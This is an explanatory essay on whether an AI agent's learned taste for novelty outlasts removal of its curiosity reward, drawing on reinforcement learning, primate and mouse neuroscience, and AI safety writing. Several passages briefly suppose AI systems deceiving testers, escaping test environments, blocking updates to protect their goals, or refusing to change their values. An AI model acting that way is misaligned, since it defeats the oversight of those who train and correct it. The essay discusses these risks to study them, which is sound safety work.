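# Whether learned novelty-seeking persists after an agent's curiosity reward is removed

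## The proposal to switch an AI's curiosity off

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent is a program that acts in a real or simulated environment, and the reward is a number produced by a rule that designers write. Usually they reward the outcome they want, such as a won game or a delivered parcel. When this task reward is so rare that an untrained agent never finds it, they often add a second reward for encountering what is new, surprising or informative. Researchers call this a curiosity reward, an exploration bonus or an intrinsic reward. Like the task reward, it is a primary reward, meaning that it is built into the agent rather than learned.

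Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using a curiosity reward for only part of an agent's training. He makes the proposal in an online series on how to make "brain-like AGI" safe, and describes the series' latest revision in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and think on principles similar to those of the human brain. Byrnes argues that such a system will need a curiosity reward early in training, that its programmers can probably turn the reward off later, and that leaving it on too long is dangerous.

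A system that knows nothing about the world or itself cannot work out that finding things out is useful, so at first something has to push it towards the unfamiliar. Small-scale experiments support this. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained agents to find a vest in a nine-room map from the video game Doom, with one point for finding it and no other reward from the game. When the start was about 350 well-chosen steps from the vest, agents without a curiosity reward never found it. Agents with one reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, though the team ran each method only three times. When the team replaced the curiosity reward with random rewards in a version with a shorter route, no agent found the vest, so extra reward alone was evidently not what helped.

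Byrnes uses the example of inventing a better solar cell to argue that the curiosity reward can later be removed. A system that already knows a great deal about the world and itself may look for new information, and even surprises, without being rewarded for it, because it has learned that this is an effective way to invent things. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), the tenth post of the series, he adds that turning the reward off should eventually make the system more capable.

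A curiosity reward is dangerous because it rewards novelty even when pursuing it harms others. Byrnes writes that a system sufficiently curious about patterns in the digits of π might wipe out humanity and cover the Earth with computers calculating more digits. Curiosity also doesn't steer a system toward any particular subject. Elsewhere in the series, he imagines a system that ignores the physical universe and spends eternity internally simulating Rule 110 (a simple rule for updating a row of cells, which generates endlessly intricate patterns).

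Byrnes is much less comfortable about the timing. Programmers may switch curiosity off too late, and nobody knows the latest safe time in advance. They might have to find the right time with a hyperparameter sweep, which means training the system repeatedly with different switch-off times and comparing the results. A sweep is harmless with today's game-playing agents, but with a general AI it would include some late switch-off times, and the systems in those runs might deceive their testers or try to escape from the test environment. He calls this a gnarly problem and says he has no great answers.

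Before the question of timing, the proposal has a gap. By the time the programmers delete the curiosity reward, the system has trained with it for a long while, and Byrnes does not discuss what happens to what it learned, either in his argument about solar cells or in the one about π. His solar-cell inventor explores because exploring helps with solar cells. On the day of the switch, a real system might also assign a high value to novelty itself, because novelty had been rewarded for months. If that value persists, deleting the reward achieves less than it appears to. It would also distort the sweep's results, since a test done soon after the switch would pick up effects of the deleted reward.

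### A part that pays and a part that learns

Byrnes's picture of the brain shows why the gap is there. He divides the brain in two. The Steering Subsystem, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up less than a tenth of the volume, and its circuits come from the genome. The Learning Subsystem is nearly everything else, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. On his account it starts life producing random output and becomes useful only through learning. The Steering Subsystem sends it rewards, among other signals, and this is how broadly similar learning machinery can end up burying nuts in a squirrel and chasing status in a human. (Byrnes says himself that this is oversimplified.)

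The neuroscience is open to dispute. Byrnes says evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably oppose the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and he is tentative about where in the brain curiosity originates. This matters much less for an artificial agent, because its program explicitly separates the part that learns from the part that steers it. Pathak and colleagues built their agent from a reward generator and a policy that learns to maximise the reward it generates. In the system Byrnes imagines, programmers write the steering part by hand, including the reward function, and training fills in the rest. They would then switch curiosity off by editing the handwritten part, and the edit itself would not change the learned part.

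The separation is imperfect because a curiosity reward needs information from the learning side. The same room surprises an agent that has never seen it but not one that has, so a fixed reward rule gives different amounts depending on what the agent has learned so far. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), Byrnes counts curiosity among the rare rewards in the technical literature that depend on what an agent is thinking as well as on what it does.

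### Doors, rewards and values

To illustrate the learning side, suppose an agent delivers parcels in a large building full of doors and earns a task reward for each delivery. Some doors lead to rooms it has never entered and others to rooms it knows, and it keeps a record of which are which. It earns a curiosity reward of 1 for entering a new room and 0 for entering a familiar one. Entering a new room takes two steps. The agent opens the door, which earns no reward, and then walks in.

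Since rewards arrive at different times, the agent needs a way to add them up. The usual one is the discounted return, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as a sum in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next step, 0.9 on the step after that, and about 0.39 on the tenth step.

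The *value function*, written V, is the agent's learned estimate of the discounted return from a given situation, action or plan. If we ignore the parcels and whatever happens after the agent enters the room, the correct value is 1 for standing in an open doorway with an unseen room ahead and 0.9 for standing at the closed door. The *policy* is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After some training, it might give an 80% chance of trying an unopened door and a 20% chance of taking a familiar one.

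An untrained agent has none of these numbers. It acquires them through the *prediction error*, the difference between what it got and what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ the one it reached, and r the reward on the way. After each step the agent moves V(s) by some fraction of δ. Suppose that fraction is a half and all values start at 0. When the agent opens its first new door, its estimates don't change, because opening gives no reward and the doorway it leads to has a value of 0. The agent then walks in, gets a reward of 1 where it expected 0, and raises the value of such doorways to 0.5. Opening the next new door still gives no reward, but it leads to a doorway that now has a value of 0.5. The prediction error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the value of a closed door rises to 0.225. After many more doors, the estimates settle near 1 for the doorway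 and 0.9 for the closed door. The agent then values opening a door nearly as much as entering the room behind it, even though opening has never itself been rewarded.

The policy can learn from the same errors. A positive error makes the action just taken more probable, and a negative error makes it less probable. Pathak and colleagues' agents used a single network with separate outputs for the value function and the policy, so past curiosity rewards affected both.

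The kind of system Byrnes has in mind would also plan, using its value function to grade a plan before carrying it out. The reward function comes in only after the plan has run, when it corrects the value function for next time. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding if they took it, but they decide by their learned estimate of the plan's value, which is low.

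### How designers put a number on novelty

The flat payment of 1 for a new room is a simplification. In practice designers use graded formulas, and Pathak and colleagues sort most of them into two broad classes. One class pays for states that the agent has seldom visited. The standard example is the count bonus

r(s) = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and β sets the scale. With β at 1, the first visit to a room earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Counting is easy in a building with numbered rooms. An agent that sees through a camera hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice, so it needs a statistical model of how familiar an image is.

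The other class pays the agent when its own forecasts fail, or for actions that reduce its uncertainty. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and receives the model's error as reward. (This error concerns observations. The prediction error δ concerns reward, and the two are separate quantities.) In the version of Pathak and colleagues the formula is

rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

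where φ(sₜ₊₁) is a compressed description of the next observation, φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the model's forecast of that description, and η is a scale factor. The compression guards against a known trap. If one of the rooms contained a television showing static, a model that forecast raw pixels would go on failing forever, and the agent would collect reward for standing in front of the screen. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained their compression on a side task, working out from two successive observations which action the agent had taken, so that it had no reason to encode anything unconnected with the agent. To test it they filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise. Their agent still found the vest every time, while one that forecast pixels did much worse.

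In both formulas, the reward for anything shrinks as the agent keeps encountering it. That decline is part of how curiosity rewards work, and it doesn't reduce the reward for things the agent hasn't encountered yet. Byrnes's switch would also remove the reward for new things.

### After the switch

Suppose the programmers of the parcel agent set its curiosity reward to 0. The value function still assigns an unopened door a value of 0.9, and the policy still tries such a door 80% of the time. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* calls a system inner-aligned when its value function agrees with its reward function. By that definition, the programmers have created an inner misalignment while removing a different misalignment. Byrnes's writing supports two opposed answers to the question of how long the new one lasts.

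One answer is that novelty-seeking disappears once its reward is removed. When the agent next enters a new room, it will expect a reward of 1 and get 0, and this prediction error of −1 will make it start to revise its expectations. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes this kind of learning as continually pulling a system's desires towards whatever is rewarded. It can remove desires as well as add them. For example, people with depression may find that things they used to enjoy have become unpleasant, and stop wanting them. In his account of the revised series, he suggests mostly ignoring the "childhood environment" of a system that has spent a long time in the real world, and looking instead at its reward function and current environment. He was writing about environments, not deleted rewards, but the same reasoning implies that early curiosity would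 not last.

The other answer is that the behaviour persists because of what the agent has learned. The agent revises this only if it keeps learning and encounters evidence that novelty no longer brings the reward. In *Perils*, Byrnes considers halting updates to a system's desires at some point so that it does not learn to exploit flaws in its reward function, though he thinks the crudest version, a single halt for everything, would fail. Programmers who did this soon after switching curiosity off would preserve the values they had hoped to remove. A capable system might also block the updates itself to protect its goals. Some learned reactions persist even while learning continues. Byrnes's example is fear of spiders, where the mere idea of a spider can set off a bodily alarm that then seems to confirm the fear, sometimes through thousands of harmless encounters.

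Byrnes remarks that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned 0. That program would never have learned to value anything. An agent that loses its curiosity reward late in training has already learned from that reward, so the MuZero example does not settle whether its novelty-seeking would persist.

An experiment by Pathak and colleagues comes closer to the real case, though it wasn't designed to test it. They trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros with curiosity as its only reward, then ran it on the third level with learning switched off. With no reward acting on it, the agent covered an average distance of 319 in the game's units. When they let it keep learning on that level, it got stuck at a hard spot, used up the novelty within reach and then received almost no curiosity reward. Its policy slowly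 degenerated, and the average fell to 98. This is imperfect evidence, because the reward ran low rather than being removed, and distance is a rough measure of novelty-seeking. Still, agents trained only on the third level averaged just 42, despite more training in total. Some of what the agent had learned on the first level evidently remained, though it may have been skill at running and jumping rather than a lasting tendency to seek novelty.

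## Different ways to remove a curiosity reward

The Mario agent lost its curiosity reward because it had used up the novelty within reach. Byrnes's programmers would remove the reward by editing the code. Neuroscientists have to put a drug into a monkey's brain to do something similar. All of these could be called removing a curiosity reward, but an agent might keep seeking novelty long after one of them and stop immediately after another.

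On the day its curiosity reward is removed, the parcel agent still values an unopened door at 0.9 and tries such a door 80% of the time.

### Five removals

Suppose the programmers set the curiosity reward to 0 and let the agent keep learning. The agent still tries the next new door with the usual probability, and opening it brings no surprise. Its estimates begin to fall only after it enters the new room and receives no reward. If it corrects its estimates by half of each error, the value of the doorway then drops from 1 to 0.5, while the value of a closed door stays at 0.9 until the agent opens another one. Byrnes's proposal raises this case, provided that the system keeps learning.

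The programmers might also freeze the agent's weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. Every new room still produces an error of −1, but the error no longer changes the weights, so the agent tries unopened doors 80% of the time in this building and the next one, for as long as it runs. An observer could easily mistake this for an unusually stubborn attachment to novelty, when the agent has had no chance to learn otherwise. The same problem would arise if developers switched curiosity off at the very end of training and then released the system with fixed weights. The Mario agent was in much the same position when it ran through an unfamiliar level with learning switched off. If a frozen agent stores its record of visited rooms in the same weights, no further room ever becomes familiar, and the agent may keep going back to one it has just left.

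A curiosity reward can also run out by itself. Suppose the agent has entered all 200 rooms in the building. The reward rule hasn't changed, but the agent collects no more curiosity reward and opens no new doors because none are left. Every new room it entered earned a reward, so it has had no reason to lower the value it assigns to newness. In a second building, it would open new doors at the old rate and collect the reward again. A drop in exploration as the world grows familiar is therefore poor evidence of what the agent would do if the reward were deleted.

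However, some agents value particular doors rather than newness in general. Under the count bonus, such an agent has to lower the value it gives a door as the reward for the room behind it shrinks. By watching this, the programmers can learn something about how quickly the agent responds to a falling reward.

The next removal needs an agent with a model of its world, that is, a set of predictions about where each action leads and what reward it brings. The programmers set the real reward to 0 and change the model's prediction for unseen rooms from 1 to 0 as well. An agent that works out its values from the model every time it chooses will now compute 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the closed door. It loses its preference for new rooms before it has opened a single one. The parcel agent, as described so far, has no such model. It looks up the stored value of 0.9, and the only way to correct that value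 is through experience. Byrnes's hypothetical system falls somewhere in between, because it would plan with a model but grade its plans by learned value. It might forecast correctly that a new room brings no reward and still give the plan a high grade. (Devaluation experiments raise the same question about animals and food.)

Finally, the programmers could disable whatever detects novelty. If a fault in the parcel agent's record of visited rooms makes every door register as familiar, the agent will choose randomly between new and old doors from the very first choice. Its value function still assigns 0.9 to any door marked as unseen, but no door is marked that way. The 80% preference returns as soon as the programmers repair the record.

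Disabling the detector is a poor substitute for deleting the reward because it also removes the cue that guided the agent to new rooms. The curiosity reward does stop, since the reward rule uses the same record and every room now registers as familiar. But losing the cue is enough to abolish the preference, so an agent with an ineradicable taste for novelty would stop choosing new doors just as quickly as one that sought novelty only for the reward. A proper test of deletion requires an agent that can still recognise and enter a new room but receives no curiosity reward for doing so.

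### Silencing the zona incerta

Researchers cannot edit a monkey's reward function. In the closest animal equivalent, they silenced neurons in the zona incerta, a small region below the thalamus, and observed whether the animal still sought out new things.

Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, used a task much like the parcel agent's building. A monkey fixed its eyes on a central spot, and an abstract pattern appeared to the left or right. When the monkey looked at the pattern, a picture replaced it. Some patterns led to pictures the monkey had never seen, and others led to familiar ones. The patterns worked like closed doors, familiar from training, and the monkeys had learned which kind of picture was behind each. Juice arrived at the same time and in the same amount wherever the monkey looked, and the new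 pictures didn't help it earn more juice later. All four monkeys still moved their eyes sooner to the patterns that led to new pictures. Three of them also did a version in which they could choose between the two kinds of pattern, and they preferred the ones that led to new pictures.

The team then recorded from single neurons. In the zona incerta, 22 of 103 neurons fired more on trials that offered novelty, and many became active before the monkey's eyes moved. To test whether novelty-seeking depended on this activity, the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the zona incerta on one side of the brain. They did this in six sessions with one monkey and five with another. The team's preprint, *Neuronal mechanisms of novelty seeking*, reports that each monkey first completed 250 trials without the drug, then started again 15 minutes after the injection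 and continued for as long as it could. In 17 sham sessions, the researchers followed the same procedure but didn't put the injection device into the brain.

The researchers measured a "novelty bias", based on how much sooner the eyes reached an object on trials with novelty than on trials without it. The bias fell significantly for objects on the side opposite the injection (P = 0.0049), but the change was not significant for objects on the same side (P = 0.12). When they averaged the two sides, the difference between drug and sham sessions was barely significant (P = 0.043). They describe the bias during the drug sessions as mostly quenched.

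The team treats the one-sided effect as a control, since a tired or distracted monkey should have lost interest on both sides. Removing a curiosity reward would make a new picture less rewarding wherever it appeared, so a loss on one side looks more like a break somewhere between novelty and eye movement, unless the brain stores separate values for left and right. This inference is fairly weak because the bias may have fallen on both sides by different amounts. A significant result on one side and a non-significant result on the other do not establish that the two sides differ.

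The drug may not have reached the part of the brain that detects novelty. Ogasawara and colleagues also recorded in 17 other brain areas and found signals predicting novelty concentrated in a part of the temporal cortex that handles object memory. These signals appeared earlier than those in the zona incerta and were less closely related to the upcoming eye movement. The researchers suggest that the cortex identifies objects that lead to novelty and the zona incerta turns this information into a shift of gaze. If so, a monkey on muscimol might still have recognised that a picture was new. This makes little difference to the question of a deleted reward, because either way the information about novelty no longer guided the monkey's choice.

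*A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in mice, inhibitory neurons in the middle part of the same region are essential for the decision to investigate an object or another mouse. In an abstract for his talk *A brain circuit for curiosity*, Ahmadlou explains that curiosity is hard to isolate because a mouse uses similar actions to explore, eat and hunt. His team therefore gave each mouse free access to two options, rewarded neither choice, and raised or lowered the activity of specific neurons with light or with drugs that act only on those neurons.

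The review *Seeking motivation and reward* reports that mice did less intensive investigation when the team reduced activity in either the pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the zona incerta or the pathway from there to the periaqueductal gray, in the midbrain. Their low-level investigation did not change, whereas general sluggishness would presumably have reduced both. But the effect applied to investigation of other mice as well as objects, so the neurons may serve something broader than an appetite for novelty.

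### At once, or over repeated trials

The timing of the drop could help distinguish a lost reward from a lost cue. When a monkey sees its first few patterns after the injection, it has not yet looked at a new picture with the region silent, so it cannot have learned that new pictures are no longer rewarding. If it already shows no hurry to reach the patterns that lead to novelty, unlearning cannot be the cause, and the drug must have removed something the monkey needs to act on novelty at that moment. If the monkey starts out as eager as before and slows down only after looking at a series of new pictures, its learned values are probably changing, as the parcel agent's would.

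Ogasawara and colleagues report the bias as one average for the trials before the injection and one for the trials after it, and either pattern could produce the same two averages. Their index also combines two kinds of trial. In one, the monkey looks at a familiar pattern to reveal a new picture, which depends on a learned prediction. In the other, a new picture appears immediately, and the monkey may look at it without having learned anything about what leads to novelty.

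Other results from the same monkeys make an immediate drop more likely. The neurons became active just before each shift of gaze. When the researchers stimulated the region electrically for 300 milliseconds, starting as an object appeared, the monkeys looked at objects on the opposite side sooner on that same trial. Stimulating the areas just above and below had no such effect. The zona incerta evidently influences a choice as it is being made, so removing that influence should have an effect on the first trial. The mouse work allows an even sharper test because researchers can switch the light on and off within a session, and a drop that comes and goes with the light can't be the result of unlearning.

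Even a gradual decline might not reflect learning, because a drug takes time to spread through tissue and monkeys get tired. The sham sessions control for tiredness but not for the spread of the drug. To separate the drug's effect from learning, some monkeys could be kept waiting after the injection without seeing anything new. If they were slow on their first trial after the wait, the drug itself would be responsible.

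A curiosity reward can also decline without a drug. In trials described in the preprint, the same initially new picture kept coming back during a session, and the monkeys spent less and less time looking at it. Activity in the zona incerta fell along with their interest. This is the animal version of a reward running out, but only for that picture, as the monkeys went on seeking new ones.

### A signal for movement in general

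All of this assumes that the zona incerta has something to do with novelty in particular. In *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior*, Hormigo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) conclude instead that the region continuously signals to other brain areas that the animal is moving. They recorded 341 neurons in and around the region while mice ran on a floating ball, and 105 of them fired strongly during movement. In another eight mice, which could move around freely, they measured the inhibitory neurons as a group and found that these became active when the animal moved, whichever way it turned. Sounds and puffs of air to the whiskers also activated these neurons, but this response largely disappeared under a light anaesthetic that also stopped the mice from moving.

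The researchers then tested how much behaviour depends on that signal. Mice learned to run to another compartment when they heard a tone that preceded a foot shock. After the researchers killed inhibitory neurons in the zona incerta, mice ran more slowly but still learned the task and avoided the shock about as often as other mice, apart from a small deficit in the easiest version. If the region mainly signals and adjusts movement, silencing it might reduce investigation because investigating requires movement, in which case the experiments would have nothing to do with curiosity.

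The monkey results are hard to explain by a general slowing of the eyes, because the novelty bias is a difference between trials with and without novelty, and slowing should affect both and largely cancel out. In the preprint, monkeys also looked sooner at patterns that would tell them whether a large or small amount of juice was coming, yet neurons in the zona incerta were no more active before those eye movements than before eye movements to uninformative patterns, so their activity did not simply reflect quick glances. The electrical stimulation is weaker evidence against this explanation, because the researchers measured how fast the eyes moved, which one would expect a movement region to affect.

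Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior by inhibiting glutamatergic cuneiform neurons*, recorded inhibitory neurons in the medial zona incerta while five mice explored a floor with holes in it. Movement alone would not explain the neurons' activity, which rose when a mouse stayed where it was and dipped its head into a hole or reared up, and fell when it set off along the wall. Even at similar speeds, the neurons were more active when the mouse was going from hole to hole than when it was following the wall.

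These findings may not conflict. The neurons that tracked novelty in monkeys were mostly towards the back and outer side of the region, where inhibitory cells may be sparse, whereas Hormigo's team studied inhibitory cells in mice. The team also tested the mice with shocks and open arenas, not with a choice between new and familiar objects. The zona incerta probably has several functions, and *Zona incerta subpopulations differentially encode and modulate anxiety* (Li, Rizzi and Tan, 2021) links it to anxiety. This matters for the mouse experiments because a frightened mouse might avoid an unfamiliar object however curious it was. Movement alone seems a poor explanation of the monkey data, but competing explanations are harder to exclude for the mice.

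### Whether there was a reward to remove

The parcel agent seeks new rooms because novelty enters its prediction error as a reward. It isn't clear that monkeys seek novelty for the same reason. Many dopamine neurons, which play a large part in learning from reward, resemble the prediction error δ in that they fire more when something better than expected happens. In Ogasawara and colleagues' task, a pattern that led to a new picture appeared unpredictably on about a quarter of the trials. If the monkey's brain treated new pictures as a reward, these neurons should have fired more when that pattern appeared. But only 1 of 32 probable dopamine neurons fired more on novelty trials, although 14 of them fired more for unexpected juice than for a signal that there would be no juice.

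If that result holds generally, monkeys may seek novelty through a system that runs alongside reward learning, and silencing that system would have no counterpart in an agent whose curiosity is a term in its reward function. However, *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection* (Wittmann et al., 2007), a brain-scanning study of people, found that cues predicting new images activated the dopamine-rich part of the midbrain more than cues predicting familiar ones. A scan can't separate dopamine neurons from their neighbours, but Ogasawara's team sampled only one of the areas where dopamine neurons lie, so those in other areas might behave differently. The zona incerta may also supply reward itself. The review *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* reports that mice poked their noses into a port more often when researchers stimulated the zona incerta's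 inhibitory neurons, and that they preferred the side where they received the stimulation. Silencing those neurons might therefore remove both a reward and a guiding signal.

The monkey experiment is evidence against one simple account of persistence, that long practice makes novelty-seeking independent of current information about novelty. These monkeys had practised extensively, and much of their preference still disappeared within a session. But they were never in the parcel agent's situation, where a new room is as easy to recognise as before but no longer brings a reward. To recreate that situation, researchers would have to leave a monkey's recognition of new pictures and its eye movements intact and block only whatever makes a new picture rewarding once it appears. They could then count how many new pictures the monkey looked at before it stopped hurrying towards the next one.

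## Leftover novelty-seeking and exploration that still pays

Suppose the programmers delete the parcel agent's curiosity reward, leave its learning and its record of visited rooms intact, and count the new rooms it enters over the following week. A high count would not prove that the old reward still affects its behavior. New rooms sometimes contain a shorter route to a delivery address, and an agent that has learned this will keep entering them to find one.

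Leftover novelty-seeking is novelty-seeking that continues after the curiosity reward is removed, even though no remaining reward supports it. To measure it, the programmers have to subtract whatever exploration the task reward would support by itself. They should also measure how long it lasts by the number of new rooms the agent encounters rather than by days. If an agent spends a year in familiar corridors and then enters the first new room it sees, its preference has lasted a year, but nothing tested it during that time.

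### Four things the agent may have learned

The agent may have learned to keep returning to particular places, such as room 17, where it once earned a curiosity reward. This isn't novelty-seeking, because room 17 is now familiar, and each trip there leaves less time for new doors. The habit is probably weak, since the curiosity reward for room 17 usually dwindles well before it is removed. It also wouldn't carry over to another building, which would have no room 17.

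If, however, the parcel agent still values unseen doors at 0.9 after its curiosity reward is removed, it is attaching value to newness in general, which is the clearest form of leftover novelty-seeking.

The agent may also have learned to investigate out of habit, in the psychologist's sense. After thousands of corridors, it would try each door handle as it passes, whatever it now expects to find behind the door. An observer who sees the agent try 80% of new doors can't tell whether it does so out of habit or because it estimates their value highly. A ceiling hatch to an unexplored loft might help distinguish the two, because a value attached to newness could extend to the loft, while a habit built around door handles would not be triggered.

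Finally, the agent may have learned to gather information because it helps with deliveries. Suppose trying a new door takes 6 steps, and one door in five hides a shortcut that saves 4 steps on each later delivery. On average, opening a door then saves 0.8 steps per remaining delivery. With 50 deliveries left, the agent can expect to save 40 steps, far more than the 6 it uses. With 5 left, it can expect to save only 4, so it should leave the door shut. The task reward reinforces this strategy before and after the switch, so further learning should preserve it, and the programmers would be worse off if it disappeared.

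### Exploring without a curiosity reward

An experiment by Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, supports the idea that task reward can sustain exploration. They trained agents with no curiosity reward or other bonus for exploring, and had them always take the action with the highest estimated value. They expected the agents to explore anyway under three conditions: the agents faced the same environment repeatedly, they could remember earlier rounds, and training credited their actions for later rewards.

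In the simpler task, the agent chose among three levers, each of which paid out with a fixed but hidden probability. After each round, the whole set had a 1 in n chance of being replaced, so it lasted n rounds on average. The other task was a version of Frozen Lake, in which the agent has to reach a goal on a small grid without falling into a hole. The agent earned a reward of 1/t for reaching the goal on step t, and each map also lasted n rounds on average. The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model that the researchers retrained to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards.

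On the performance scale, 0 is the average score of an agent acting at random and 1 is that of an agent with perfect knowledge. When a set of levers lasted 30 rounds on average, the agent scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61. Thompson sampling is a standard method that randomly guesses each lever's payout within the range the evidence allows, then pulls the lever with the highest guess. The agent's score fell to 0.51 with sets of 10 rounds, 0.33 with 3 and 0.04 with 1, which is indistinguishable from chance. In Frozen Lake, the corresponding scores were 0.67, 0.44, 0.25 and −0.05.

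Memory mattered just as much. When the agent's memory held only 32 tokens (the units in which the model reads its record), its score on the levers dropped to −0.05. Frozen Lake rounds take up more of the record, and cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 was enough to make the score there collapse to 0.12.

The third condition mattered less. Rentschler and Roberts trained some agents to maximise only the current round's reward, which removed any incentive to learn something for later. On the levers, these agents did about as well as before, and their choices varied at first and settled down as evidence accumulated. But in Frozen Lake the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41. The researchers suggest that the model's estimates vary with the details of its record in a way that resembles Thompson sampling, though they have no theory to establish this. If they are right, some exploration comes from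 neither a liking for novelty nor a plan to use what it reveals.

The scores measure exploration only indirectly, because an agent that can't remember what it found, or never meets the same levers twice, will score badly however much it explores. The maps of where agents went in Frozen Lake are more direct. In one example, agents explored widely in the first rounds and later kept mostly to the path to the goal. But in some trials agents never found the goal, and in others they found it early by luck and stopped exploring.

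The agents also didn't have to do the first exploring themselves, which is the stage when Byrnes thinks a curiosity reward is needed. The researchers trained them entirely on recordings of random play, and began each test by filling the agent's memory with more random play. The experiment shows that an agent with enough experience to learn from can acquire a useful exploration strategy from task reward alone. The researchers didn't train any agents with a curiosity reward, so the experiment can't show what happens to an agent that has both the strategy and a liking for novelty.

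### The argument that liking novelty is unnecessary

Byrnes's case for switching curiosity off relies on a capable system exploring as a means to an end, as his solar-cell inventor does. Other writers defend the same idea more generally, starting from the premise that an agent with difficult goals in a world it only partly understands must notice and investigate surprises. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, accepts this in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, but separates the behaviour from two other things people call curiosity: an evolved drive and a pleasure we value for its own sake. He compares it with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee can avoid a truck without fearing death, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if the truck hit it.

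The next premise is that an agent can judge from its existing goals how much investigating is worthwhile. Decision theorists call this the value of information, and the calculation about shortcuts and remaining deliveries is a simple example. One objection is that some discoveries can't be foreseen. Someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity may find treasure that no calculation would have led them to. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds that a capable mind can notice that some apparently pointless investigations have led to something useful, learn which kinds did, and set aside time for them. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but look into discoloured ground only when that took little effort.

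If all these premises hold, a capable agent can do the useful part of exploration without liking novelty. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, reaches a similar conclusion in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* by considering how agents learn. He argues that agents learn to explore when exploring increases reward, and otherwise don't. Exploring is worthwhile only if the environment is unpredictable but still learnable, and if the agent can remember and use what it finds and lasts long enough to make up for the reward it gave up while exploring. This fits the results on levers and Frozen Lake well. Branwen adds that a fleet of robots pooling their experience might explore without any single robot behaving curiously. Each could commit to a different hypothesis, and the fleet could learn from the failures.

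The premise about judging what is worth investigating is weakest for a young system, which hasn't yet seen enough investigations succeed or fail. A commenter on Soares's essay argues that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but that a curiosity drive is a very effective way to become a superintelligence in the first place. The commenter therefore expects powerful AIs to have such drives by default. If the commenter is right about the early stage, the argument shows only that a mature system could do without a liking for novelty, not that it will lose one it acquired earlier.

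### What becomes of a liking already learned

*If Anyone Builds It* gives reasons to expect either outcome. An AI that starts out with a basic curiosity drive might choose to replace it with a more efficient calculation, because time spent on useless puzzles leaves less for everything else it wants. But a footnote acknowledges that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information.

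The same page also imagines an AI that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to turn itself into one that wants happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted novelty for its own sake would refuse to replace that desire with a calculation, because it would then encounter less novelty. This makes replacement look less likely. The AI might still accept it for the sake of efficiency, but only if its other goals outweighed its desire for novelty.

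The parcel agent can't rewrite itself, so its case is simpler. If shortcuts make the average unseen door worth 0.3 in task reward, further learning should lower its estimate from 0.9 towards 0.3 rather than 0. In this sense the liking becomes the strategy, because the same stored number now reflects a real benefit. The strategy is still crude, because an agent with a single value for all unseen doors will also open broom cupboards, which never contain a shortcut, until it learns to treat them differently.

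The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives commonly grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea after becoming a rich banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work costs him money. Allport also wrote that if curiosity is not an instinct, it must be an acquired motive with just as much force.

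This would be leftover novelty-seeking in an AI, but Allport's everyday cases don't rule out a remaining reward. The banker may miss the company or the excitement of life at sea, and either could have been rewarding all along. Allport's experimental cases are better controlled but more modest. In one, rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. In another, a researcher twice put an irritating coating on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making many cleaning movements, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Allport acknowledges that the study doesn't show whether the habit was permanent. He also accepts that a simple conditioned reflex, such as a dog salivating at a bell, readily dies out if food never follows.

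Allport expected behaviourists to explain such cases by cues that still surround the person. For example, an angler who has always fished on balmy June days may feel the urge to fish whenever the weather turns warm. He replied that this explanation treats people as too passive, because someone with a strong interest seeks out the things that feed it. His reply doesn't rule out that those things are rewarding.

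William McDougall, who traced all motives back to instincts, had raised the harder objection that if practised activities become motives in their own right, walking and dressing should be among our strongest passions. Allport conceded the point and narrowed his claim, saying that a skill drives behaviour while someone is still mastering it but is usually just a tool once perfected. He thought lasting interests such as art and science keep their force because nobody ever finishes them.

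On the narrower version, a well-practised routine of trying door handles should lose its appeal, while an interest in new things might last indefinitely because there is always more to discover. But the parcel agent's learning rule doesn't reward it for having something left to finish. If people find progress towards mastery rewarding from birth, then Allport's scientist is still receiving a primary reward that closely resembles a curiosity reward. Allport may therefore have described human interests accurately without identifying anything that would sustain the parcel agent's liking for new things.

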